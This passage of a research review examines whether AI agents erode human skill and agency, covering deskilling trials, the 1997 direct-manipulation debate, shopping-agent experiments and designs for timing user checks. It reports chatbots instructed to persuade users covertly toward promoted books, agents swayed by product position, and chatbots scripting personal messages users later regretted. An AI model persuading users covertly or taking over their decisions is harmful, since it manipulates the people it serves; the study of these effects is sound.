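The Polish doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and three months of using AI on some days is very little time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be closer to complacency than to lost ability, and it might well wear off if the AI were permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant decline when they tested doctors after removing the AI, so they also think the Polish effect may be temporary.

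AI may not have caused the Polish decline. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more people from the waiting list. Detection with the AI on was also somewhat lower than before the centres had it, which could be due to chance, lost skill, different patients or busier doctors. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

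The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss, though. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors allows a final detection rate of about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have fallen by 5 percentage points. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could hide some harm caused by the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal.

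### Programmers who were still learning

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant, running on the old GPT-4o model, that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

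Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI had more debugging to do. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

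The quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the abilities a supervisor needs most, but not writing code. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, including among people who had programmed for seven years or more. Experts have to learn new tools throughout their careers, so they may also fail to acquire skills when they use AI.

Some of the programmers who used AI still learned a good deal. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway.

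The study took about an hour, and participants were told to finish the tasks as fast as possible. Programmers who needed Trio for their jobs might have tried harder to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant in the study, because agents require even less participation.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an actual agent. They had 54 computer science students build a variation on tic-tac-toe as a web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Both ran on GPT-4.1, another old model. The students then answered questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

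The students with the agent built better games but understood their code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They still did slightly better at adding the features, apparently because they had better code to start from. Balepur and colleagues report that this advantage reverses after adjusting for the quality of the first version. But the agent had influenced the first version, so random assignment no longer protects the adjusted comparison from bias. The experiment shows clearly that the students knew less about their own code, but it doesn't show that they became worse programmers.

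### What happens over months

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) is the registered plan for a longer randomised trial. One group of lawyers would get training and an AI tool for drafting and critiquing patents, use it in their daily work for three months, and take tests at the start and end. The other group would work as before. Expert raters would score the tests without knowing who had used AI.

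The Signal, a newsletter, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part in the study. At the end, the AI group outscored the other lawyers by 0.32 standard deviations on a test taken without AI. Among senior lawyers, the gap was 0.45. According to a summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), junior lawyers had no average gain, but more of them did very well and more did badly.

This trial is the best evidence against the idea that regular AI use generally erodes skill, because it randomly assigned working professionals and tested them without the tool. However, the training may have helped as much as the AI did, and a drafting tool leaves more of the work to the lawyer than an agent would. Google also had an interest in the outcome, since its staff helped run the trial and the plan mentions goals for acquiring users of a Google product. The results for at least some juniors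 fit the worry that AI use keeps people from acquiring skills in the first place.

Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who hadn't reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Finalists had no clear shortfall. But Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and the change in how people practised didn't coincide neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

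*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and found that confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. The paper treats this as a sign of eroding skill, but it measured only confidence, and users may have been overconfident at first. Lower confidence could still increase dependence, since people who doubt they can do a job alone have more reason to delegate it.

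None of these studies tests whether delegating work erodes people's skill and thereby makes them worse at supervising. To test that, researchers would have to measure how many of an agent's errors people catch, have some of those people delegate work for months, and then measure again. The evidence linking skill to supervision comes mainly from comparisons between different people. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, found that programming skill, but not experience with agents, was associated with catching silent defects. Balepur and colleagues likewise found that students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. It is plausible that someone who loses skill would also supervise less well, but these studies did not observe that happening in anyone.

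### Some skills aren't worth keeping

A programmer who forgets a command's exact syntax loses little if an agent can supply it in a second. Forgetting how to trace a wrong total back to its cause is more serious, because the programmer may need to do that when the agent is wrong. A general measure of skill can therefore fall without supervision getting worse.

People may also gain skills in directing agents, such as writing clear requests or devising tests that would expose a mistake. These could partly replace the old skills. With an agent, novices in Balepur and colleagues' study wrote code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students, but background knowledge still mattered for understanding the result. An employer who judges staff only by finished work could easily overlook differences in understanding.

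AI can also teach. Yao describes an experiment in which high school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised their practice grades by 48%, but did 17% worse than other students in exams without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam results. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant were faster during its outages than they had been before they got it.

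Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a University of Minnesota trial in which using AI early in a project helped students even in later stages, when they no longer had it. This may be because they had learned something or because they had better material to work from. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the long-term effects are unknown.

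In several of these cases, the AI left much of the thinking to people. An agent that returns a finished document usually leaves the user little thinking to do, unless the user asks how it produced the document.

### When lost skill becomes expensive

Skill is worth maintaining if somebody may have to take over from the agent. Suppose a bookkeeper stays in practice by doing some of the accounts by hand for two hours a month, or 24 hours a year, and can therefore fix the problems after an agent failure in 20 hours instead of 40. The practice saves time overall only if the agent fails more than 1.2 times a year on average. A more reliable agent makes the practice harder to justify, unless a failure also means missing a deadline or paying a fine. An outage could also affect every company that uses the same agent, and they would all need skilled bookkeepers at the same time.

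Lost skill also weakens a company's bargaining position with the agent's supplier. Say an accounting firm can prepare a tax return by hand for $100, so it turns down an agent that costs $120 per return. The supplier cuts its price to $60 for two years, and the firm switches. By the time the price goes back up to $120, the staff are out of practice and preparing a return by hand costs $150. The firm keeps using the agent at the price it once refused, and the supplier could charge nearly $150.

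*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of people who copy their more successful peers. A temporary period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI after prices have gone back up. People do seem to respond to price, since participants in a logic puzzle experiment asked for more AI help when the researchers made it cheaper (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026). But the model is theoretical, and the accounting firm can still switch to a rival's agent or retrain its staff. With 1,000 returns a year, getting the cost per return back down to $100 would save the firm $20,000 annually.

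Retraining requires somebody who still knows how to do the work, so the supply of future experts may matter most. Juniors become experts partly by doing work that an agent can now do more cheaply. A law firm that pays juniors to draft without an agent bears the whole cost of training them, while a competitor can hire them once they are skilled. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, even if they will all need senior lawyers in 15 years.

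Employers might not notice the shortage coming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that current data on AI use show how people apply their existing skills much better than they show whether people are forming new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. But the senior patent lawyers, who kept the clearest benefit once they no longer had the AI, had presumably learned to draft without it.

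## Does controlling a computer by chat give users more agency or less?

People who want to do a job without an agent need the skill to do it and software they can operate themselves. For decades, that software has mostly relied on direct manipulation, such as dragging files and pressing buttons. With an AI agent, people type a request instead. Two computer scientists argued over this change in 1997, before most people could try it.

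### The debate of 1997

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term "direct manipulation". Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built early software agents that learned a user's interests and acted on them. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences.

Shneiderman wanted users to understand what they see, stay in control and take responsibility for what they do. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity, with a slider for removing films that were too long and a button for showing only one type, such as dramas. Another program plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Odd lines of dots, which the researchers first took for a bug, turned out to represent young people from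 one county who had all come in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person notices in a tenth of a second. According to a press release from CHI 97 (1997), one of the two conferences, his side argued that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and that direct manipulation is the best way to provide them.

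Maes replied that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people had more to keep track of than they could manage, which leads them to delegate. People also don't want to do some jobs, however good the tools are. Maes would have left a car engine repair to a mechanic even with a perfect interface for doing it.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title suggests. Maes insisted that users must be able to bypass the agent, and worked on tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. Shneiderman accepted automation below the surface if the part that users see stayed predictable. Both arguments are now dated in one respect. Shneiderman dismissed natural language as a way to control computers because the products that used it had failed, which was fair at the time. Agents also now send email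 and spend money, so their mistakes can do far more harm than a wasted click.

During one debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera and gave part to the manufacturer, whose design didn't show the photographer what was in focus.

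### Two gulfs

That camera was easy to operate and hard to check. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes the difficulties of operating and checking a system as two gulfs, often called Norman's gulfs. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and what they have to specify to the system. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether they have succeeded. For example, if an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, a gauge that shows only the current level makes them work out the speed by comparing readings. A gauge that shows the speed narrows the gulf of evaluation.

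Hutchins and colleagues also distinguish two ways of building an interface. In a conversation, the person and the computer exchange descriptions of things that aren't in front of the user. In a model world, the things are on the screen and visibly change when the user acts on them. Direct manipulation uses a model world, and its great strength is that users can see whether each action is getting them closer to their goal. But it is poor at repetition, at precision and at handling a whole class of things at once. For repetitive operations, Hutchins and colleagues recommend a script, a written description of what to do.

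Until recently, writing a script took training, but language models accept ordinary sentences. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) points out that this narrows the gulf of execution, the gap between what a user wants and knowing how to get the computer to do it. The paper adds that the gulf of evaluation, the gap between what the computer did and the user's understanding of it, may widen because the output is less predictable and harder to judge. An agent can widen this second gulf further by changing files that the user isn't looking at.

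Subramonyam and colleagues also describe a third gulf, the "gulf of envisioning", which users face before they type anything. They may not know whether the model can do the task, how to instruct it, or what a good result would look like. Conventional software helps by displaying what it can do, but an empty text box doesn't. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this gulf as a core challenge, although the study it cites on people leaving out necessary detail dates from 2023.

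### Sorting 2,000 photos

Suppose someone has 2,000 photos in one folder. They want a separate folder for each of 14 trips, a folder with every picture of their grandmother, and the best 20 pictures for an album.

Sorting the photos by trip is easy to do by hand. The file manager can list them by date, so the user selects a block, drags it into a new folder and repeats this 13 times, which takes about seven minutes. The software can't pick out photos of grandmothers, so the user has to look through all 2,000 thumbnails. At one second each, that takes 33 minutes. Choosing photos for the album takes a little longer, but by then the user has seen every photo. They may have noticed that the funniest ones are of a neighbour's dog and decided to make a different album.

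With an agent, the user types one sentence and makes coffee while it works. The agent reports that it has made 14 trip folders, found 212 pictures of the grandmother and chosen 20 for the album. The gulf of execution has almost disappeared, and the user has saved most of an hour.

Users can check for some mistakes more easily than others. A user can look through the 212 pictures and remove a great-aunt in less than four minutes. But to find pictures of the grandmother that the agent missed, the user would have to look through the other 1,788, which takes half an hour, almost as long as doing the job by hand. A user who looks only at the new folder will see the wrong inclusions but not the omissions, and will therefore tend to think the agent did better than it did.

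The album is even harder to judge, because there is no error to find. The user sees 20 pleasant pictures but none of the ones they might have preferred. They could ask for another selection, but they would need a reason to think a better one exists.

### What chat lets people do

The strongest evidence that chat expands what people can do comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and identified the meaningful decisions in each and whether the user or Claude made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

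This resembles Maes's example of the mechanic, since the user decides what needs fixing and leaves the details to someone else. However, the percentages count every decision equally, even though a detail such as how a program handles refunds can matter more than several planning decisions. Claude also made about 30% of the decisions about what to do.

People outside the software industry did nearly as well as those in it. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% of everyone else's. The shares with at least partial success were 89% and 88%. One example of a user outside the industry is a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses across a folder of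 contracts. Without an agent, the lawyer would probably have had to hire a programmer or read every contract.

Understanding the task made more difference than occupation did. The model used the conversation to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, not in programming generally. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can be rated an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script must apply to the accounts and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong.

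| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so people may need only a working knowledge of their subject to direct an agent well. The comparison accounts for differences in the type and value of the work. But the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Novices may also run fewer tests, which would leave less evidence of success even when the work was good.

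Anthropic couldn't observe what happened after the session. The lawyer's script might pass its tests and still miss a type of clause, and a lawyer who can't read code would struggle to discover that. People outside coding jobs who try a coding agent are probably also unusual among their colleagues. The study is still good evidence that many people can now do technical work they couldn't do before, and the models have improved since April.

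Disabled people may gain even more. An audience member at the 1997 debate asked what direct manipulation offers someone who is blind. Shneiderman agreed that it depends heavily on sight, but said that blind people are often good at navigating by spatial relationships and that he thought speech would be useful to disabled users. For someone who can't see a screen or hold a mouse, the alternative to an agent may be asking another person for help, so even an imperfect agent could provide more independence and privacy. But a blind user who asks an agent to sort photos can't check the result by looking, and has to rely on a description, possibly from the same agent. Anthropic's study doesn't identify disabled users, so it can't show how these gains and losses compare.

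### Choices that disappear from view

A page of search results at least shows people that there are alternatives, whereas chatbots often give one answer. Ghosh and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, argue that single, authoritative answers in an agreeable tone reduce user agency by removing the friction that prompts people to think for themselves.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether chat makes it easier to steer people. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a promoted book about 20% of the time. They also randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the shop.

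| Version of the shop | Participants who chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search, with promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, with promoted books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade without showing it | 40.7% |

Replacing search with chat raised the figure by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34 points. The main danger is therefore the provider's instructions to the chatbot, which users can't see. Only 22% of participants in the third version and 15% in the last reported any bias. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

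The experiments don't show that people ended up with worse books. The promoted books were picked at random, and participants who chose under persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar for it. A real shop would have more reason to promote whatever earns it the most.

When an agent does the shopping, the user may not see the other products at all. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models buy everyday products from a mock shop that displayed eight at a time. The models are now old, but the experiment shows how much a purchase can depend on which model a person uses. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit 45% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler.

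A product's position also affected how often it was chosen, and the effect differed between models. The researchers' estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4%. Instructing a model to ignore position didn't solve the problem. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, so a customer whose preferences hadn't changed would have started to receive different products.

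However, Allouah and colleagues told the models that the shopper had no particular requirements. When the request named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always complied. The models were also less likely to buy products with a "Sponsored" tag, so an agent may protect people from some of the advertising they would see when shopping themselves.

Maes, who argued for agents in 1997, later helped test how easily shops can influence them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models pairs of products to choose between, and added cues such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the two. Thirty people made the same kinds of choices. Depending on the cue, people's choices shifted by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points, and some models' choices shifted by more than 90.

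Part of that difference may reflect reasonable behaviour. The cues included price and customer ratings, and an agent that knows nothing about the user's tastes has good reason to buy the cheaper or better-rated product. An agent that changes its choice because of the order in which the products appeared is harder to defend, though the user may lose little if the two are equally good. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) similarly notes that experiments on which products a model picks don't measure how much the buyer benefits.

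Users who choose for themselves from a visible list are still open to outside influence. When the retailer Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing model rose, although neither its price nor its quality had changed. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) cite this example in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, which presents a mathematical model of what happens when an AI either recommends two products or buys one with the customer's approval. In one result, the way products are paired leaves some customers worse off with the AI's two recommendations than with the two products the shop used to show them, even though the recommendations include the best product for them at a lower price than before.

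Suppose a laptop is worth $1,000 to a customer and costs $600. The only alternative in the shop is worth $400 to them and costs $300, so they buy the first laptop and come out $400 ahead. Now suppose an AI assistant finds a third laptop elsewhere, worth $800 to them and priced at $420, while the price of the first falls to $580. The assistant shows both and correctly ranks the first above the third. But the customer now notices the $160 difference in price more than the difference in quality, and buys the third. They come out $380 ahead, $20 less than before, when the first laptop would have left them $420 ahead.

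In this example, the customer would have been better off if the agent had bought the best laptop itself. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the AI knows exactly what each product is worth to the customer. Guo and colleagues also show that once sellers adjust their prices, either arrangement can leave customers as a whole better or worse off.

### Handing over personal decisions

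Most people won't mind much if an agent chooses their stapler. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They used an AI model to find conversations with the potential for "disempowerment", which they define as a user forming false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their values.

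Each severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe forms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so these figures are approximate.

The cases closest to delegation are those in which a chatbot scripted users' personal messages. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, received the exact words and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them, and apparently sent them unchanged. A few came back with regrets, and Sharma and colleagues quote the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had actually acted against their values in about one conversation in 5,500. This is probably an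 underestimate, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average, but gave much lower ratings to those in which they went on to regret an action. People seem to enjoy having someone else decide until it goes wrong, so a company that relies on immediate ratings could easily train its models to take over more decisions than users would want on reflection. Sharma and colleagues note that people may also just like to defer, which isn't always a mistake.

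These users still had to copy the message and press "send". An agent with access to their accounts could do both for them, which would remove their last chance to reconsider. People who asked for scripts might use an agent in the same way, though a study of chat advice can't show how many would.

### Five measures of agency

The evidence is mixed, partly because it concerns different aspects of agency. The same five questions apply to both ways of controlling a computer.

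| Question | Direct manipulation | Chat with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can the user get done? | What they have the training, time and physical ability to do | Much more, especially without technical training |
| Who chooses? | The user, among the options on the screen | The user for whatever the request specifies, and the agent for the rest |
| What can the user see? | The objects, and each change as it happens | Mainly the agent's report, unless they inspect the result |
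| What can they undo? | Usually the last step, before taking another | Whatever the agent kept a record of, often after many steps |
| Can they leave, or do without? | Yes, if they can take their files with them | Only if there is another way to do the job |

Chat clearly gives users more agency on the first question and usually gives them less on the third. The answer to the second depends on how much users specify and whether they care about the details they leave out. Analysts in the farming trial deferred to their agent even on choices they cared about, so a user who can make a choice won't necessarily make it.

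Controlling a computer by chat can make mistakes harder to catch early but easier to undo. Someone who drags photos into the wrong folder will probably notice after the first few, but an agent that misunderstood the request may move all 2,000 before the user notices. In Anthropic's study, a single instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If the agent kept a record of the moves, it could reverse them all in response to one sentence, while a person might need an hour to do it by hand. If the agent permanently deleted the blurred photos, though, the user can't recover them through any interface.

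Agents can make it easier for customers to switch shops, but they can also make it harder to switch agents. According to Guo and colleagues, Amazon's shopping service now covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and its agent can buy tens of millions of them on the customer's behalf. A customer no longer has to learn each merchant's website. But an agent that has spent a year learning someone's preferences is hard to replace if its provider stores those preferences. The sorted photos carry less of this risk because they sit in ordinary folders that any program can open.

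People may also lose the skills they need to do without the agent. Sharma and colleagues don't consider this disempowering in itself, and compare it to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after adopting satellite navigation. That is reasonable as long as the agent keeps working and nobody can use it to choose people's goals for them. Maes's condition that users must be able to bypass the agent is stricter, and it would no longer be met if companies stopped maintaining buttons and menus because most customers had stopped using them.

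### For whom, and for which tasks?

Chat adds most to the agency of people who know what they want and would recognise a good result but couldn't produce it themselves, such as the accountant who doesn't know Python. A complete novice also gains, since a 15% chance of verified success is better than none, but is less able to tell a good result from one that only looks good. A professional photographer may gain nothing when adjusting a colour, because moving a slider is quicker than describing the shade.

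Whether chat gives users more agency depends on the task as much as the person. Chat suits repetitive, reversible jobs that a rule can describe, such as renaming files or grouping photos by trip. Direct manipulation works better when people discover what they want by looking, as when they choose photos for an album. Writing a message to a partner may be part of deciding what one thinks, in which case an agent that saves the user that time also takes over some of the decision.

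When an agent shops for a customer, how much control the customer keeps depends on who pays the agent's provider. If the agent has no reason to favour a seller, a customer who states a budget and a preferred brand keeps most of the control that matters to them. If the agent has such a reason, the customer might still control the brand but lose control over everything they didn't mention. The agent could also influence what they mention. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses simulated customers to examine whether a shopping agent can steer a purchase through the questions it asks.

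Users can work with an agent and direct controls in the same program. Maes imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlights films the user might like while the sliders and all the other dots stay on the screen. A photo program could likewise have the agent show thumbnails in proposed groups but move nothing until the user accepts. The user could drag the great-aunt out of the grandmother's group, or select three pictures and type "more like these, but outdoors", since it is easy to identify the examples by pointing and to describe the change in words.

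If the agent put doubtful cases in a separate group, the user might also find most of the missing pictures of the grandmother without looking through all 1,788 others. This would narrow the gulf of evaluation, provided the agent is good at identifying doubtful cases.

Showing people alternatives doesn't protect them from an agent that is trying to sell them something. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the chat versions of the shop displayed the recommended books in a row that participants could swipe through. Most participants still chose a promoted book when the chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

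## Which designs keep human judgement where it matters?

A photo program that shows its proposed folders before moving any files lets the user step in while mistakes are still easy to fix. Designers of other agents have to decide when to interrupt people and what to show them. People approve by reflex when an agent asks too often, but if it asks too rarely, they may learn about a choice only from its consequences.

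### Asking at the right moments

Two years after Shneiderman and Maes published their debate, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining automation with direct manipulation. Horvitz worked on LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut estimated from the text of each email how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then drafted one, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

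Suppose a correct draft saves a minute, an unwanted one takes two minutes to notice and remove, and answering a question takes 10 seconds.

| What the software does | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts it | Saves 60 seconds | Costs 120 seconds |
| Asks first | Saves 50 seconds | Costs 10 seconds |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, asking is better than doing nothing when 50p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 17%. Acting without asking is better than asking when 60p − 120(1 − p) > 50p − 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 92%. The software should ask when p is between those two thresholds.

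How sure software should be before acting depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should then be surer. Suppose an agent can save the user a minute by booking a non-refundable flight without asking, but an unwanted booking would cause 20 hours of trouble. The agent should ask first unless it is about 99.9% sure that the user wants the flight. Software can also do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. An AI travel agent could similarly reserve a room that the user can cancel for free.

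This calculation assumes that people answer the question correctly. If they refused only 14% of unwanted appointments, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, asking would never be the best option in this example. They would have to refuse more than a quarter of unwanted appointments for asking to be the best option at even one value of p.

LookOut made one decision per email, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin later steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use agents and found that they usually dealt with mistakes by looking at the result, searching the agent's steps for the first error, explaining how to fix it and waiting while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

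Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The agent gets each step right with probability p. The user needs c seconds to confirm a result, g to inspect each step when looking for an error, and k to explain a correction, and the agent needs r seconds to redo a step. The expected time to finish is then

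T(i, j) = c + p^(j−i)·V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1)·(1 − p)·[(m − i)·g + k + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j at which the first error could occur. V(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) across all choices of the next check, and it is zero once the user has confirmed the last step. A computer can find the best schedule by working backwards from the end. In the full model, the times and probabilities can vary by step.

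In one example, a task has 16 steps, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. If the first error came before a check after step 8, the check saves the agent from redoing eight steps. If the error came later, it saves the user from inspecting eight steps. When the agent gets 91% of steps right, the check takes 10 seconds and saves about 48 on average. At 99%, it saves only about 8 seconds, which is less time than it takes. Based on their full calculation, Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend checking almost every step when accuracy is 70% or lower, and only once, at the end, when it is 99%.

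In a test of the model's schedules, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds. They cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

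The experiment probably overstates how much time intermediate checks save, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the study's accuracy rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of real runs would have had no errors, and the checks would only have slowed those runs down. More reliable agents would reduce the saving further.

Checks can also prevent serious mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and takes seven steps before paying for a flight, it has about a 7% chance of making a mistake by then. If any mistake would cause 20 hours of trouble, the expected loss is about 80 minutes, which justifies a one-minute check before the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but their experiment didn't test this.

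The model also requires a clear difference between right and wrong. In the initial study, one agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether this was a mistake. A well-timed prompt to confirm the hotel wouldn't have shown them the alternatives.

### Showing the choices an agent made

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose an Agentic Path Map, which shows people the agent's choices once it has finished, along with other defensible choices and the results they would have led to. The teacher planning the aquarium trip would see the prices for residents and non-residents side by side. The map has to appear before the agent buys the tickets, but the agent can find the prices without interrupting anyone.

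In the experiment, 48 participants with some knowledge of statistics considered whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and how group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. Each question had nine defensible analyses. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw either all nine or the lowest, middle and highest. They gave their own estimates before and after seeing the analyses.

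The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result. Someone who first estimates 0, sees a result of 10 and changes their estimate to 6 gives that result a weight of 0.6.

| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Distance of final estimate from the middle result, in standard deviations | −0.95 (−1.78 to −0.10) | −0.45 (−1.66 to 0.77) |
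| Reading time, in seconds | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Mental effort due to the task's complexity, from 1 to 9 | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Mental effort due to the presentation, from 1 to 9 | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |

Seeing several analyses made people rely less on an extreme one, but it took more than two extra minutes of reading and somewhat more mental effort. The single result was always extreme, so the benefit would probably be smaller if the agent's answer were near the middle. The researchers departed from their registered plan by excluding some very large or negative weights.

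Showing three analyses may have worked about as well as showing nine because the three already included the lowest, middle and highest results, so the other six added little to the overall picture. But this comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, and the intervals are wide enough that nine could be clearly better. Showing three mainly saves the reader's time, because the agent still has to run all the analyses to find which three to show.

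People didn't always use the alternatives well. Some became less certain or settled on the middle result, which seems sensible. But four looked for a single correct analysis, and one chose the analysis closest to what they already believed. A company could similarly misuse such a display by choosing the analysis that gives the answer it wants.

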